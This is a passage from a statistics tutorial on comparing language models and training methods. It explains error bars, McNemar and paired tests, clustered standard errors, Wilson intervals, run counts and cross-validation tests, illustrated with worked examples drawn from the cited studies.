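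Averaging also changes what the experiment measures. In one of Wang's examples, model A has a 60% chance of answering each true/false question correctly and model B has a 61% chance. With enough repeated answers, B's lead becomes highly significant. But if each model answered each question many times and gave its most common answer, both would score 100%. The average is the right measure for users who ask once, but a poor one for users who can ask repeatedly and check the results.

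### The prompt, the answer extractor and the grader

Singh tested how much the presentation of questions affects the scores of one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Removing the markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply raised the score from 41.5% to 46.0% on 400 questions from MMLU, a knowledge test, but lowered it from 57.5% to 47.5% on 200 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Repeating a run with one prompt gives a more precise score for that prompt, but learning how the model does with prompts in general requires trying several.

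The program that finds the final answer in a model's response can matter even more. Singh's testing software came with two of these filters for GSM8K, one strict and one flexible. The strict filter threw out 617 of 1,000 responses, and 336 of those were correct by the study's own check. The model had written a dollar sign before the number, which the strict filter did not accept. Switching to the flexible filter raised the model's score on the same responses from 0.232 to 0.566.

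Repeating the test would not have revealed this error, because the model would have written dollar signs again and the filter would have rejected them again. A paired comparison doesn't protect against it either. If model B writes "18" where model A writes "$18", the strict filter gives B a large and highly significant lead. Singh's case concerns one small model, but with any model it takes little work to check for such errors by reading a sample of the responses that the program marked as wrong.

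When answers are too open-ended for a program to check, researchers often use another language model as a grader. The choice of grader and the wording of its instructions affect the score. Using data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of answers, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that the usual 95% confidence intervals became less reliable as the number of items grew.

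Suppose the choice of grader typically shifts a score by 1.5 points, and a test of 1,000 questions has a standard error of 1.5 points. A 95% confidence interval that ignores the grader's effect contains the true value only about 83% of the time. With 100,000 questions, the standard error falls to 0.15 points but the shift stays the same, so the interval contains the true value only about 15% of the time. Averaging over several graders and wordings reduces the shift, while asking the same grader again reduces only its random errors.

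### Hardware and agent environments

AI agents work through a task in many steps, running commands and reading the results, so small differences can grow. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 attempts from three models, each with two sets of supporting software and two temperatures, and ran each combination ten times. Two attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then followed different strategies. The gap between an agent's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. This gap overstates the typical error of a single run, because the best and worst of ten runs are usually about three standard deviations apart. Still, it is large enough that two runs of the same agent can look like an improvement of 2 or 3 points.

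Rankings are less likely to change between runs when the gaps between scores are larger. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up software, ran eight agents three times. Their average scores had standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points across runs, yet the same agents came first, second and last every time.

The instability is often concentrated in some of the tasks. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, ran one agent five times on each of 32 test cases. The agent passed the automatic checks every time on 15 cases, failed every time on one, and had mixed results on the other 16. These checks accounted for about 60% of the variance in the agent's overall score, more than the language model that graded its work.

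The computer a test runs on also affects the result. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that work through a command line, differed by 6 points between the setups with the most and the least computing resources. Repeating runs on one setup cannot remove that difference. For version 4.0, the maintainers of Terminal-Bench followed Anthropic's method, running the tasks with plenty of spare resources and then choosing limits that do not affect the scores. Agents now run into fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0.

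### Which source an error bar covers

One of Bjarnason and colleagues' agents solved 34.4% of the 500 tasks on average over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The usual formula gives a standard error of √(0.344 × 0.656 / 500), or 2.1 points, for a single run, including the luck in the choice of tasks. By the law of total variance, the tasks account for √(2.1² − 1.5²), which is another 1.5 points. The same data therefore supports four different error bars:

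| What the score estimates | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Performance on these 500 tasks, from ten runs | 0.5 points |
| Performance on these 500 tasks, from one run | 1.5 points |
| Performance on similar tasks, from ten runs | 1.6 points |
| Performance on similar tasks, from one run | 2.1 points |

The largest of the four figures is about four times the smallest, and a reader who sees only "34.4% ± 0.5" might take it as evidence about software repair in general. The figures also treat the tasks as independent, which makes the last two somewhat too small. None of the four includes the variation from a new training run, a different prompt or a slower computer.

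Wang criticises the paper that introduced Terminal-Bench because its confidence intervals cover only the variation between runs, even though the benchmark has fewer than 100 tasks and most readers want to know how agents would do on other tasks.

Differences between kinds of task can cause much more variation than the sampling of answers or the choice of questions. Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025), in *From tests to effect sizes*, tested four language models on the same reading questions in several languages, with scores out of 100. Within a language, the average standard deviation was 0.4 to 0.8 points from the sampling of answers and 0.6 to 1.2 points from the choice of questions. Between languages, it was 5 to 12 points. An error bar of 1 point on a model's German score may therefore be correct but give almost no indication of how well the model would do in Hindi.

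## Which test fits two models that answered the same questions?

Papers often report only each model's score and the number of questions. From these, we can compute standard errors of 1.42 points for A and 1.45 points for B. If the scores were independent, the standard error of their difference would be √(1.42² + 1.45²), or 2.0 points. A's 2-point lead would then be about one standard error, with a p-value of 0.32.

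With the standard error of 1.2 points calculated earlier, the same lead has a p-value of 0.09. The larger p-value comes from an unpaired analysis, which treats the scores as if the models had answered different questions, and the smaller one comes from a paired comparison.

### What pairing removes

The variance of a difference has three terms:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is large when the models tend to be right on the same questions. For right-or-wrong answers, it is the share of questions that both models get right, minus the share they would both get right if their successes were unrelated. Here that is 0.64 − 0.72 × 0.70, or 0.136. The variance per question is therefore 0.2016 + 0.2100 − 0.2720 = 0.1396, compared with 0.4116 in the unpaired analysis. Without pairing, the researcher would need almost three times as many questions to get the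 same standard error of 1.2 points.

When two models' scores have about the same variance, pairing multiplies the variance of the difference by 1 − r, where r is the correlation between their scores on each question. For A and B, r is 0.66. Anthropic reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models on popular benchmarks, so pairing typically reduces the standard error by 16% to 45%. (Miller gives an example with a correlation of 0.5 in which the variance falls by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9, but the formula gives a fall of a half, to 1/12.)

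Pairing helps little when the two models' scores are weakly correlated, either because the models have different strengths or because most of the variation comes from randomness in sampling answers, which pairing does not reduce. If model A tends to succeed where model B fails, the correlation is negative and the paired standard error is larger than the unpaired one, but it is still correct.

Researchers have to use an unpaired analysis when the models answered different questions or when only total scores are public. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a paper about a software library for such tests, compared nine models using their published scores on the 14,042 questions of MMLU. After a correction for 36 comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were not significant. If the models had a typical correlation of 0.5, a paired test would probably have found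 all three significant.

### McNemar's test

The coin-flip calculation at the start gave A's lead a p-value of 0.11, not 0.09, because it was the exact version of McNemar's test. The approximate version replaces the coin flips with a bell curve. If only A is right on b questions and only B is right on c, the test statistic is

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

For A and B, this is 20/√140 = 1.69, and the p-value is 0.091. Both versions require right-or-wrong scores and independent questions. The approximate version also requires enough discordant questions for the bell curve to be a good approximation.

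The usual advice is to use the exact test when there are few discordant questions. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (Mitra, 2026), which describes software for large evaluations, sets the limit at 10, and Chandrahas sets it at 25. But the exact test is stricter than it needs to be, because only certain splits are possible, and this makes it worse at detecting real differences. With 140 discordant questions, the most even split that is significant at the 5% level is 83 to 57, which has a p-value of 0.035, so the test has a false positive rate of 3.5% instead of 5%.

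The mid-p test subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided p-value. For A and B, an 80–60 split has a probability of 0.016, so the p-value falls from 0.108 to 0.092. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated the false positive rates of these tests in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs.

| Version | Average false positive rate | Highest rate | Pairs needed to detect a 25-point difference with 80% power |
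|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate | 4.3% | 5.4% | 42 |
| Approximate with continuity correction | 1.9% | 3.6% | 50 |
| Exact | 2.0% | 3.7% | 49 |
| Mid-p | 3.5% | 5.0% | 43 |

The continuity correction, which subtracts 1 from the gap between b and c, brings the approximate test's results closer to the exact test's. Fagerland and colleagues advise against both the corrected test and the exact test. The uncorrected approximate test's false positive rate exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, though never by much, and the mid-p test's rate never exceeded 5%. The averages include many scenarios with success rates close to 0 or 100%, where all the tests are stricter, so the false positive rates in a typical comparison are probably closer to 5%.

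The choice between the exact and mid-p versions can matter even in a fairly large study. In one of their examples, 161 cancer patients had their response to treatment measured before and after a further course of therapy, and only 22 changed, 16 for the better and 6 for the worse. The exact p-value is 0.053 and the mid-p value is 0.035. Researchers who see both values before choosing can report the one they prefer, so they should choose the version beforehand.

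### Scores that are not right or wrong

A grader may score each answer from 1 to 10, or a researcher may average several answers to each question. For such scores, the standard choice is the paired t-test. It takes the difference between the models on each question and divides the average difference by its standard error:

t = m / (s / √n)

Here m is the average of the n differences and s is their standard deviation. The p-value comes from the t distribution, which is slightly wider than a bell curve when n is small, to allow for uncertainty about s. The test requires that the questions are independent and that m would roughly follow a bell curve over repeated experiments.

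The paired t-test is a reasonable choice for right-or-wrong answers when there are many questions, but not when there are few. Williams says that it cannot be applied to such answers, because the differences can only be 1, 0 or −1. However, the average of 1,000 such differences has a distribution close to a bell curve, and for A and B the t-test gives a p-value of 0.091, the same as the approximate McNemar test. For the 20 problems in the earlier illustration, where one method won 8 and the other 1, the t-test gives 0.015, while the exact test gives 0.039 and the mid-p test 0.021.

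For differences that do not follow a bell curve, Mitra recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and compares the ranks of the wins with those of the losses. Unlike the t-test, it does not test the average. A model that is slightly better on most questions and much worse on a few can come out ahead on the Wilcoxon test but have a lower average score. If the claim is about the average score, a permutation test is a better fit.

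A permutation test estimates how large a gap would appear if it made no difference which model gave which answer. For each question, the researcher randomly swaps the two models' answers or leaves them in place, then recalculates the gap. After thousands of repetitions, the p-value is the share with a gap at least as large as the real one. When the score is accuracy, swapping changes the gap only on questions that exactly one model got right, so the permutation test is the exact McNemar test done by simulation.

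The number of repetitions limits how small the p-value can be. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026), which compares ways to classify Reddit comments, ran a permutation test on 900 predictions and reported no p-value below 0.0001. It also ran a Wilcoxon test on five scores per model, one for each part of the data. An exact two-sided Wilcoxon test on five pairs cannot give a p-value below 0.0625, so it cannot be significant at the 5% level even if one model wins all five.

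### Measures that need resampling

Some measures are not averages over questions, so there is no difference on each question for a t-test to use. One is the F1 score of a classifier, which combines precision (the share of the items it flags that are correct) and recall (the share of the relevant items that it finds):

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP, FP and FN count the true positives, false positives and false negatives in the whole test set. BLEU, a measure of translation quality, likewise adds up matching phrases over the whole test set before calculating a score. The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so it depends on pairs of examples.

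F1 is also the name of a different measure, used in reading comprehension, which scores the word overlap between each answer and the correct one. A t-test suits averages of these scores, as well as averages of BLEU scores calculated separately for each sentence.

For measures calculated on the whole test set, a permutation test can supply the p-value and the bootstrap can supply a confidence interval. The bootstrap simulates drawing a new test set. The researcher draws n questions at random from the n in the test set, allowing repeats, and calculates the difference between the two models' scores on that draw. After a thousand or more draws, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. Both models must be scored on the same draw, as in *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025), to keep the benefit of pairing. For the area under the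 ROC curve, the DeLong test is another option that uses a formula.

*Contrastive Decoding* mistakenly calculates one-sided p-values "in the direction of the observed effect", which counts only results that favour whichever method came out ahead. This halves the p-value, so a 5% threshold gives about 10% false positives. A's lead over B would have an approximate one-sided p-value of 0.045 and would look significant. A one-sided test is legitimate only if the researcher chose the direction before seeing the data.

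| Measure | Sample | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | Fewer than about 25 discordant questions | McNemar, mid-p version |
| Right or wrong | More discordant questions | McNemar, mid-p or approximate |
| A score for each question | A few dozen questions or fewer, or a few extreme differences | Permutation test |
| A score for each question | More questions | Paired t-test |
| F1, BLEU or area under the curve for the whole test set | At least a few hundred items | Permutation test for the p-value, bootstrap for the interval |

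All of these tests assume independent questions.

### Questions that come in groups

Many benchmarks ask several questions about the same passage of text, or translate one problem into several languages. A model that misunderstands the passage may get all of its questions wrong, so ten questions about one passage provide less evidence than ten questions about ten passages. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, a method from the social sciences:

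SE² (clustered) = SE² (usual) + (1/n²) × the sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) over pairs of different questions in the same group

Here sᵢ is the score on question i, s̄ is the average score, and each pair counts twice, once in each order. The product is positive when both scores are above average or both are below it. If a model tends to get questions in the same group right or wrong together, the sum is positive and the standard error grows. To compare two models, the researcher replaces each score with the difference between the two models' scores on that question. Miller measured the effect on three benchmarks with Anthropic's models.

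| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Usual standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM (maths in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

The variance of a single model's score on DROP is about nine times what the usual formula gives, so the benchmark's 9,622 questions give only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. The ratio may be smaller for the difference between two models' scores, because a hard passage tends to be hard for both.

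When all groups have the same size m, grouping multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between two questions in the same group. Survey researchers call this factor the design effect. If the 1,000 questions answered by A and B come from 100 passages with 10 questions each, and the differences between the models have a correlation of 0.1 within a passage, the variance is multiplied by 1.9 and the standard error rises from 1.2 to 1.6 points. The confidence interval for A's lead widens to between −1.2 and 5.2 points, and the p-value rises to 0.22. Even with this weak correlation, the 1,000 questions give only about as much precision as 530 independent ones.

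McNemar's test doesn't account for questions being grouped by passage. A simple alternative is to average the differences between the models' scores within each passage and run a paired t-test on the 100 averages. Permutation tests and the bootstrap still work if the researcher swaps or draws whole passages instead of single questions.

Williams gives an extreme case, in which four classifiers detected whether each of three mice was visible in a video. The test set had 20,343 items, one for each mouse and second of video, but they came from only 176 combinations of a mouse and a two-minute clip. A hidden mouse will probably still be hidden a second later, so Williams averaged the scores within each combination to get 176 observations. If the seconds within a clip were perfectly correlated, treating them as independent would make the standard error almost 11 times too small. With 176 observations,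 the difference between logistic regression and a small neural network had a p-value of 0.38. Williams acknowledges that averaging may discard some information, but even the 176 observations may not be fully independent, because the three mice share 60 test clips.

The clustered standard error becomes unreliable when there are few groups. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026), 100 maths problems came either from 100 different templates or from 10 templates with 10 variants each. The standard deviation of one model's score was 2.7 points in the first case and 9.2 in the second. With 10 templates, ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time, and a bootstrap that drew whole templates raised this to 85%. On SWE-bench Verified, intervals from the same kind of bootstrap contained the true score 53% of the time when 40 tasks came from two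 code repositories, and 0% when they all came from one, since a single repository gives no information about how repositories differ.

Qiu addressed this by estimating ρ from other data, such as earlier models' results on the same benchmark, and multiplying the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. For the average score on single attempts, this raised coverage (the share of intervals that contain the true score) to between 93% and 98%. Coverage was as low as 76%, however, for the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds.

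A grouping calls for an adjustment only if a new version of the benchmark would draw new groups. A new reading test would have new passages, but a new maths test might have the same mix of algebra and geometry. Qiu found that ordinary intervals for a maths benchmark contained the true score 58% of the time when the mix of subjects and difficulty levels changed from draw to draw, and 99% of the time when the mix was fixed.

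### Small benchmarks

The interval used so far, an estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent draws roughly follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this approximation is poor for small benchmarks, which are increasingly common because expert questions are expensive to write.

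If a model answers 19 of 20 questions correctly, its confidence interval runs from 85% to 105%, which includes impossible scores. If it answers all 20 correctly, the estimated standard error is zero, and the interval implies that the model will never make a mistake. The bootstrap has the same problem, because resampling 20 correct answers always gives 20 correct answers.

Bowyer and colleagues measured coverage in simulations with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, drawing each model's true accuracy uniformly between 0 and 100%. The 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. Much of the shortfall comes from perfect and zero scores, which give intervals of zero width. When every accuracy is equally likely, so is every score from 0 to N, where N is the number of questions, and 2 in N + 1 of the intervals have zero width. That is half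 of them with 3 questions, 18% with 10, 6% with 30 and 2% with 100.

For a single model's accuracy, they recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval that treats all accuracies as equally likely beforehand. If the model answers k of n questions correctly, so that its observed accuracy is p = k/n, the Wilson interval is

(k + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± z √(np(1 − p) + z²/4) / (n + z²)

where z is 1.96. Since z² is about 4, its midpoint is roughly the score the model would have with two more right answers and two more wrong ones, as Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, explains. For 19 correct answers out of 20, it runs from 76% to 99%, and for 20 out of 20, from 84% to 100%. For model A's 720 out of 1,000, it runs from 69.1% to 74.7%, almost the same as the usual 69.2% to 74.8%. The Clopper-Pearson interval guarantees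 at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary.

Anglin also found that the usual interval and the ordinary bootstrap were the least accurate methods in simulations with 10 to 250 items. For F1, Anglin proposes adding one or two imaginary items to each cell of the table of true and false positives and negatives before running the bootstrap. Precision and recall are each calculated from only part of the test set. If only 300 of 2,000 texts are in the category of interest, the recall estimate depends on those 300 alone.

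Miller, by contrast, recommends the usual formula and considers the bootstrap unnecessary except for complicated measures or sampling schemes. But that advice is for benchmarks with many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that the formula works with thousands. They decline to name a cut-off, because it depends on the setting. For a single score, accuracy matters as well as size, as a direct calculation of coverage shows:

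| Questions | True accuracy | Coverage of usual 95% interval | Coverage of Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 72% | 92% | 96% |
| 20 | 95% | 64% | 92% |
| 100 | 72% | 94% | 94% |
| 100 | 95% | 88% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 72% | 95% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 94% | 95% |

Miller's formula is therefore safe with about 100 or more questions for models of middling accuracy, but a model with 95% accuracy requires closer to 1,000. The Wilson interval is about as easy to calculate and does at least as well in every row, so it is the better default for a single right-or-wrong score.

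For comparing two models on the same questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that every non-Bayesian interval they tried fell well short of its stated coverage in small samples, and they recommend a Bayesian interval that accounts for the pairing. The number of discordant questions, which only one of the models answers correctly, matters most. Two models that score 99.0% and 98.5% on 1,000 questions might disagree on only 11, with the better model right on 8 and the other on 3. The approximate McNemar test then gives a p-value of 0.13 and the exact test 0.23, so the choice of method changes the p-value substantially even with 1,000 questions.

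## How do you test a claim about a training method?

McNemar's test and the paired t-test on questions compare two trained models. They cannot show that one training method is better than the other, because training both models again could reverse which one scores higher.

Suppose that model A, trained with a new method, scores 2 points higher than model B, trained with the standard method, on a test of 10,000 questions. A's lead has a p-value of about one in ten million. But if accuracy varies between runs of either method with a standard deviation of 2 points, two models trained with the same method will differ by at least 2 points about half the time.

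### Each run counts once

To test a claim that one training method is better than another, researchers train several models with each. Every run needs a new random seed and data order, and ideally a new hyperparameter search. The researchers calculate one score per model and compare the two sets of scores. The sample size is the number of runs, regardless of how many questions each model answers.

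Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, give the variance of the gap between two methods' average scores:

Var(gap) = (σ²_A + v_A) / n_A + (σ²_B + v_B) / n_B

Here σ² is a method's variance between runs, v is the variance that comes from testing on a limited number of questions, and n is the number of runs. Asking more questions reduces v but leaves σ² as it was. With the accuracies of A and B and a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, the formula gives:

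| Runs per method | Questions per model | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 3.5 points |
| 1 | 10,000 | 2.9 points |
| 2 | 1,000 | 2.5 points |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1.6 points |
| 5 | 10,000 | 1.3 points |

A second run of each method helps more than ten times as many questions.

These figures assume that each model answers its own set of questions, but usually all the models answer the same benchmark. A test across runs then supports a claim about how the two methods compare on that benchmark, which Knopov and Shvai think is usually what researchers want to know. If the claim also covers other questions of the same kind, the test has to account for the choice of questions. Knopov and Shvai cite the MultiBERTs project, which trained the language model BERT 25 times and calculated confidence intervals by resampling the runs and the test examples together.

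A test of a training method should count each training seed, not each answer, as one observation. If five models per method answer 1,000 questions each, treating the 5,000 answers per method as independent gives a standard error of 0.9 points for the gap between methods instead of 1.6. Two equally good methods would then appear significantly different about 25% of the time. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with random rewards, warns against pooling answers this way and counts each seed once, even though each model answers 200 questions. Models saved at several points during one run are not independent, so the study averages their results before comparing seeds.

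### What a few runs can show

Suppose the team trains three models with each method. The new method's models score 72%, 74% and 76%, and the standard method's score 66%, 68% and 70%. Every model from the new method beats every model from the standard one, so the new method looks clearly better.

If you train three runs with each of two methods, and every run of one scores higher than every run of the other, a two-sided permutation test gives a p-value of 0.10. There are 20 ways to divide six scores into two groups of three, and two of them are this lopsided, one in each direction. This is the lowest p-value the test can give with three runs per method. With four runs per method the minimum is 2 in 70, or 0.029, and with five it is 2 in 252, or 0.008.

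Welch's t-test compares two independent groups without assuming that they have the same spread. It divides the difference between the averages by √(s²_A/n_A + s²_B/n_B), where s is the standard deviation of a method's scores and n is its number of runs. For the same scores, it gives a p-value of 0.021. This p-value is lower because the test also assumes that scores follow a bell curve, and three runs are far too few to check that.

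Small experiments also miss real differences. If the new method is truly better by one standard deviation (2 points in this example), a t-test with five runs per method has about 29% power, and the team would need about 17 runs per method to reach 80%. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning for language models, Verma (2026) estimates that detecting a gain of 5 points takes about 16 seeds per method, a gain of 3 points takes 44, and a gain of 2 points takes 99. At the usual 80% power, those figures imply a standard deviation of about 5 points between runs.

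*Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) compared its new method with baselines in one noisy environment. With five seeds per method, a rank-based test found no significant difference. With fifteen, the same test gave a p-value below 0.002 against each baseline. A simulation suggested that, if the baselines' worst results were 1.5 times as bad, the test had a power of 33% with five seeds, 69% with ten and 84% with fifteen. These percentages are rough because the simulation drew on only the five original seeds.

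### The lesson of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Results vary so much between runs that researchers confronted the problem early. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained ten agents to make a simulated robot run, with the same algorithm and settings but different random seeds. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t-test gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016.

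Those two numbers are averages over the whole course of training, so they don't come from an ordinary test on ten final scores. They also describe only one of the 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five. The experiment shows that five runs per group can produce a convincing false difference, but not how often this happens.

*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) measured how often statistical tests find a difference where none exists. It repeatedly drew two groups from 42 runs of one algorithm and tested for a difference between them. With five runs per group, the bootstrap gave false positives about 10% of the time, and Welch's t-test gave them slightly more than 5% of the time. The problem mostly disappears with larger groups. *GEP-PG* (2018) compared 20 runs of an algorithm with 20 other runs of it, repeating this 1,000 times, and the t-test and the bootstrap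 each found a difference in at most 5.1% of repetitions. The t-test therefore keeps false positives fairly close to 5% even with few runs, and its main weakness is low power.

Colas and colleagues also compared two versions of an algorithm that differed in how the agent explores. With five runs each, the average rewards were 3,523 and 4,905, and the p-value was 0.10. They calculated that a test with five runs each would miss a true difference as large as the observed one 51% of the time, and that a test with ten runs each would miss it 19% of the time. When they ran ten, the difference was significant. But their calculation uses the threshold of a one-sided test. A two-sided test would miss the difference nearly two thirds of the time with five runs each, and would need about 13 runs each to find it 80% of the time.

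The calculation also needs an estimate of the standard deviation, and an estimate from a small pilot study can be much too low. Colas and colleagues show that an unlucky five-run pilot could lead researchers to use seven runs per method when 17 are necessary. They recommend a pilot of at least 20 runs, which is larger than the experiment they were planning. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* suggests a pilot of about ten runs.

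In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal and colleagues combine results from many tasks to learn more from few runs. Their stratified bootstrap resamples the runs separately within each task, recalculates the overall score, and repeats this many times to get a confidence interval. To check the intervals, they treated 200 runs of one algorithm as the truth and drew 10,000 smaller sets from them. The intervals were good with about ten or more runs per task, but too narrow with three.

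They also recommend reporting the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores. One extreme run affects it less than it affects the ordinary mean, but it can hide the fact that a method fails completely in a tenth of its runs. The bootstrap resamples runs, not tasks, so its confidence interval applies only to the tasks in the benchmark.

A single task provides less data. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calculated several kinds of 95% confidence interval from ten runs of one algorithm on one task, and four of the intervals did not contain the average of 250 runs. In that example, accurate bootstrap intervals required about 20 runs.

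### When a run is too expensive to repeat

Few teams can train a large language model 17 times, so one option is to repeat small runs more often than large ones. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) used three to five seeds per size for one group of models with up to 64 million parameters, and one to three seeds at 163 and 431 million. Its largest models, with 7 billion parameters, had two or three seeds in most comparisons and one in a few, and the paper identifies which results come from a single run. This design shows whether an effect is stable across seeds in small models, but a single large run cannot test the assumption that large models vary as much as small ones.

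You can also train both methods with the same seeds and compare them seed by seed, much as you would compare two models question by question. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) did this with 30 seeds to compare two designs for agents that explore mazes. Each seed fixes the order of the training maps, so any luck in that order affects both designs. Before the first run, the researchers wrote a plan under which they chose three pilot seeds and a random number generator picked the other 27, so they could not select favourable ones.

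Sharing seeds is less useful when there are only three. *Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics* (2026) analysed three shared seeds as pairs. If one method wins on all three, a two-sided sign test, which counts wins, still gives a p-value of 0.25. The 95% interval from a paired t-test extends 4.3 standard errors either side of the mean difference, compared with 2.8 for an unpaired test on the same six runs. Pairing therefore narrows the interval only if the two methods' scores correlate above about 0.5 across seeds, and three seeds are too few to check that.

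A team that can run each method only once can still publish the comparison, but only as a result about the two trained models, not the methods. Verma re-examined earlier claims by this standard and retracted the claim that a model compressed to four bits per weight performed as well as the 16-bit version, because it rested on a single seed.

### Many runs from one dataset

When data is scarce, researchers often reuse it through cross-validation. Ten-fold cross-validation divides a dataset into ten parts, trains ten models on nine parts each, and tests each model on the part left out. Comparing two methods this way gives ten differences in performance, and a t-test on them seems natural.

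However, the ten differences are not independent. Any two of the models share eight of their nine training parts, so a few unusual examples can affect almost all the models. Repeatedly splitting the data at random is worse, because the test sets overlap too. The t-test assumes independence, so it underestimates the standard error.

Dietterich simulated two algorithms with the same overall error rate, each better on a different half of the population. A good test should rarely find a difference between them.

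| Test | What the researcher runs | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired test of two error rates | One training set, one test set | Too many in some cases |
| McNemar's test | One training set, one test set | Few |
| Paired t-test on random splits | Many random splits | Far too many |
| Paired t-test on ten-fold cross-validation | Ten folds | Somewhat too many |
| 5×2 cross-validation test | Five repetitions of two-fold cross-validation | Acceptable |

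Dietterich recommends the 5×2 test for algorithms that researchers can run ten times, and McNemar's test for those they can run only once. The simulation favored McNemar's test because it involved no training, and so left out the random variation that training causes. McNemar's test also had a good false positive rate in experiments with real algorithms, but Dietterich warns that it is suitable only when variation from training is small. It is therefore rarely suitable for neural networks.

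The 5×2 test was Dietterich's own invention. Each of its five repetitions divides the data at random into two halves, trains both algorithms on each half and tests them on the other. This gives two differences in error rate per repetition, and the statistic is

t = d₁ / √((s²₁ + s²₂ + s²₃ + s²₄ + s²₅) / 5)

where d₁ is the first of the ten differences and s²ᵢ is the variance of the two differences in repetition i. Under the null hypothesis, t approximately follows a t distribution with five degrees of freedom, so a result is significant at the 5% level if t is above 2.57 or below −2.57. Dietterich put a single difference on top because the average over overlapping folds was sometimes badly wrong. The price is that the result can depend on which half comes first. The test also trains every model on only half of the data, and the better algorithm on half may not be the better one on all of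 it.

Nadeau and Bengio took a different approach in 2003 and corrected the standard error. The overlap between splits makes the differences correlated, so averaging more of them cannot shrink the variance to zero, as with runs that share one hyperparameter search. Their corrected resampled t-test assumes that the correlation, ρ, equals the share of the data in the test set, which leads to

t = m / √((1/J + n_test/n_train) × s²)

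where m is the average difference over J random splits, s² is the variance of the differences, and n_test and n_train are the sizes of the test and training sets. The ordinary t-test has only 1/J in the brackets.

Suppose 30 random splits, each with a third of the data for testing, give an average difference of 2 points with a standard deviation of 4. The ordinary t-test gives a p-value of 0.01. The corrected test adds 1/2, the ratio of test data to training data, to the 1/30 that multiplies the variance. This makes the standard error four times as large and raises the p-value to 0.50. With the ordinary test, a researcher could make almost any gap significant by splitting the same data more times.

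Researchers also apply the correction to cross-validation. If its assumption about ρ, which is a rule of thumb, is right, the ordinary t-test on ten folds has a false positive rate of about 15%. Boulesteix, Hable and colleagues (2013) point out in *A Statistical Framework for Hypothesis Testing in Real Data Comparison Studies* that every such method estimates the variation between datasets from a single dataset. They knew of no widely accepted test that did this well.

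### Many datasets

Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing the methods on several independent datasets, with one score per dataset, so that the sample size is the number of datasets. Each score can safely come from cross-validation, because the test no longer uses the variation between folds. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) set out what became the standard procedure.

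For two methods, Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test instead of the paired t-test. A gain of 2 points on an easy dataset may not be comparable to a gain of 2 points on a hard one, and a single unusual dataset can dominate an average. Suppose that the new method and the standard one produce these scores:

| Dataset | New method | Standard method | Difference | Rank by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
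| 1 | 83.0 | 80.0 | +3.0 | 5 |
| 2 | 91.5 | 91.0 | +0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 64.0 | 65.0 | −1.0 | 2 |
| 4 | 72.0 | 70.0 | +2.0 | 4 |
| 5 | 59.0 | 55.0 | +4.0 | 6 |
| 6 | 78.5 | 77.0 | +1.5 | 3 |

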